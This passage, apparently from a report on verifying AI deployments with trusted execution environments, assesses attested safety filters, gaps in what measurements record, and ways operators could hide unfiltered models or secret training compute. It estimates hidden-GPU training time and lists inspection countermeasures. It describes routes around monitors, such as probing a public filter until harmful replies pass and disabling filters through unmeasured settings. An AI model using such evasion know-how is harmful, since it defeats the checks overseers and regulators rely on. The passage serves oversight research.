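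The filter was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. In a test on real chatbot messages, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Since the filter is public, a dishonest developer could also test replies against it until harmful ones got through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as evidence of safety.

In these tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, not in the TEE. The evidence therefore showed that the program had asked for a verdict, but users still had to trust the service that gave it. Both this prototype and the Cambridge one used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon is both the cloud operator and the root of trust for these enclaves, so neither prototype would have protected users from Amazon.

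#### What the records leave out

A genuine record can still omit something important. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized settings missing from the measurement. If one of those settings can turn off a filter, the operator can disable the filter without changing the measurement.

Regulators also have no standard list of evidence to request, either in the research literature or in official guidance. Forough and colleagues suggest that a company might have to show which model, tool policy and hardware processed regulated data, and which steps took place inside a TEE. KNOX, the design that records each tool call, could supply part of this evidence.

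The hardest thing to prove is that nothing else ran. An operator could show an auditor a well-behaved virtual machine while a second one on the same hardware ran a different model with no filter. The two machines are isolated from each other, so the first could not detect the second. If an operator hides a share f of N GPUs, each doing r operations per second, a secret training run reaches T operations after

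t = T / (f × N × r)

seconds. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations per second. Hiding 1% of that capacity would be enough to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 116 days.

Inspectors could look for the missing computation by comparing the declared work with the building's power use and network traffic. They could also repeat randomly chosen jobs, or set a GPU a task that it can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Counters inside the chip would measure the computation more precisely, but researchers have shown that an attacker can use such counters to extract secrets from a TEE. Gloria Z thinks a combination of these checks might work, but lists the problem among those without a settled design.
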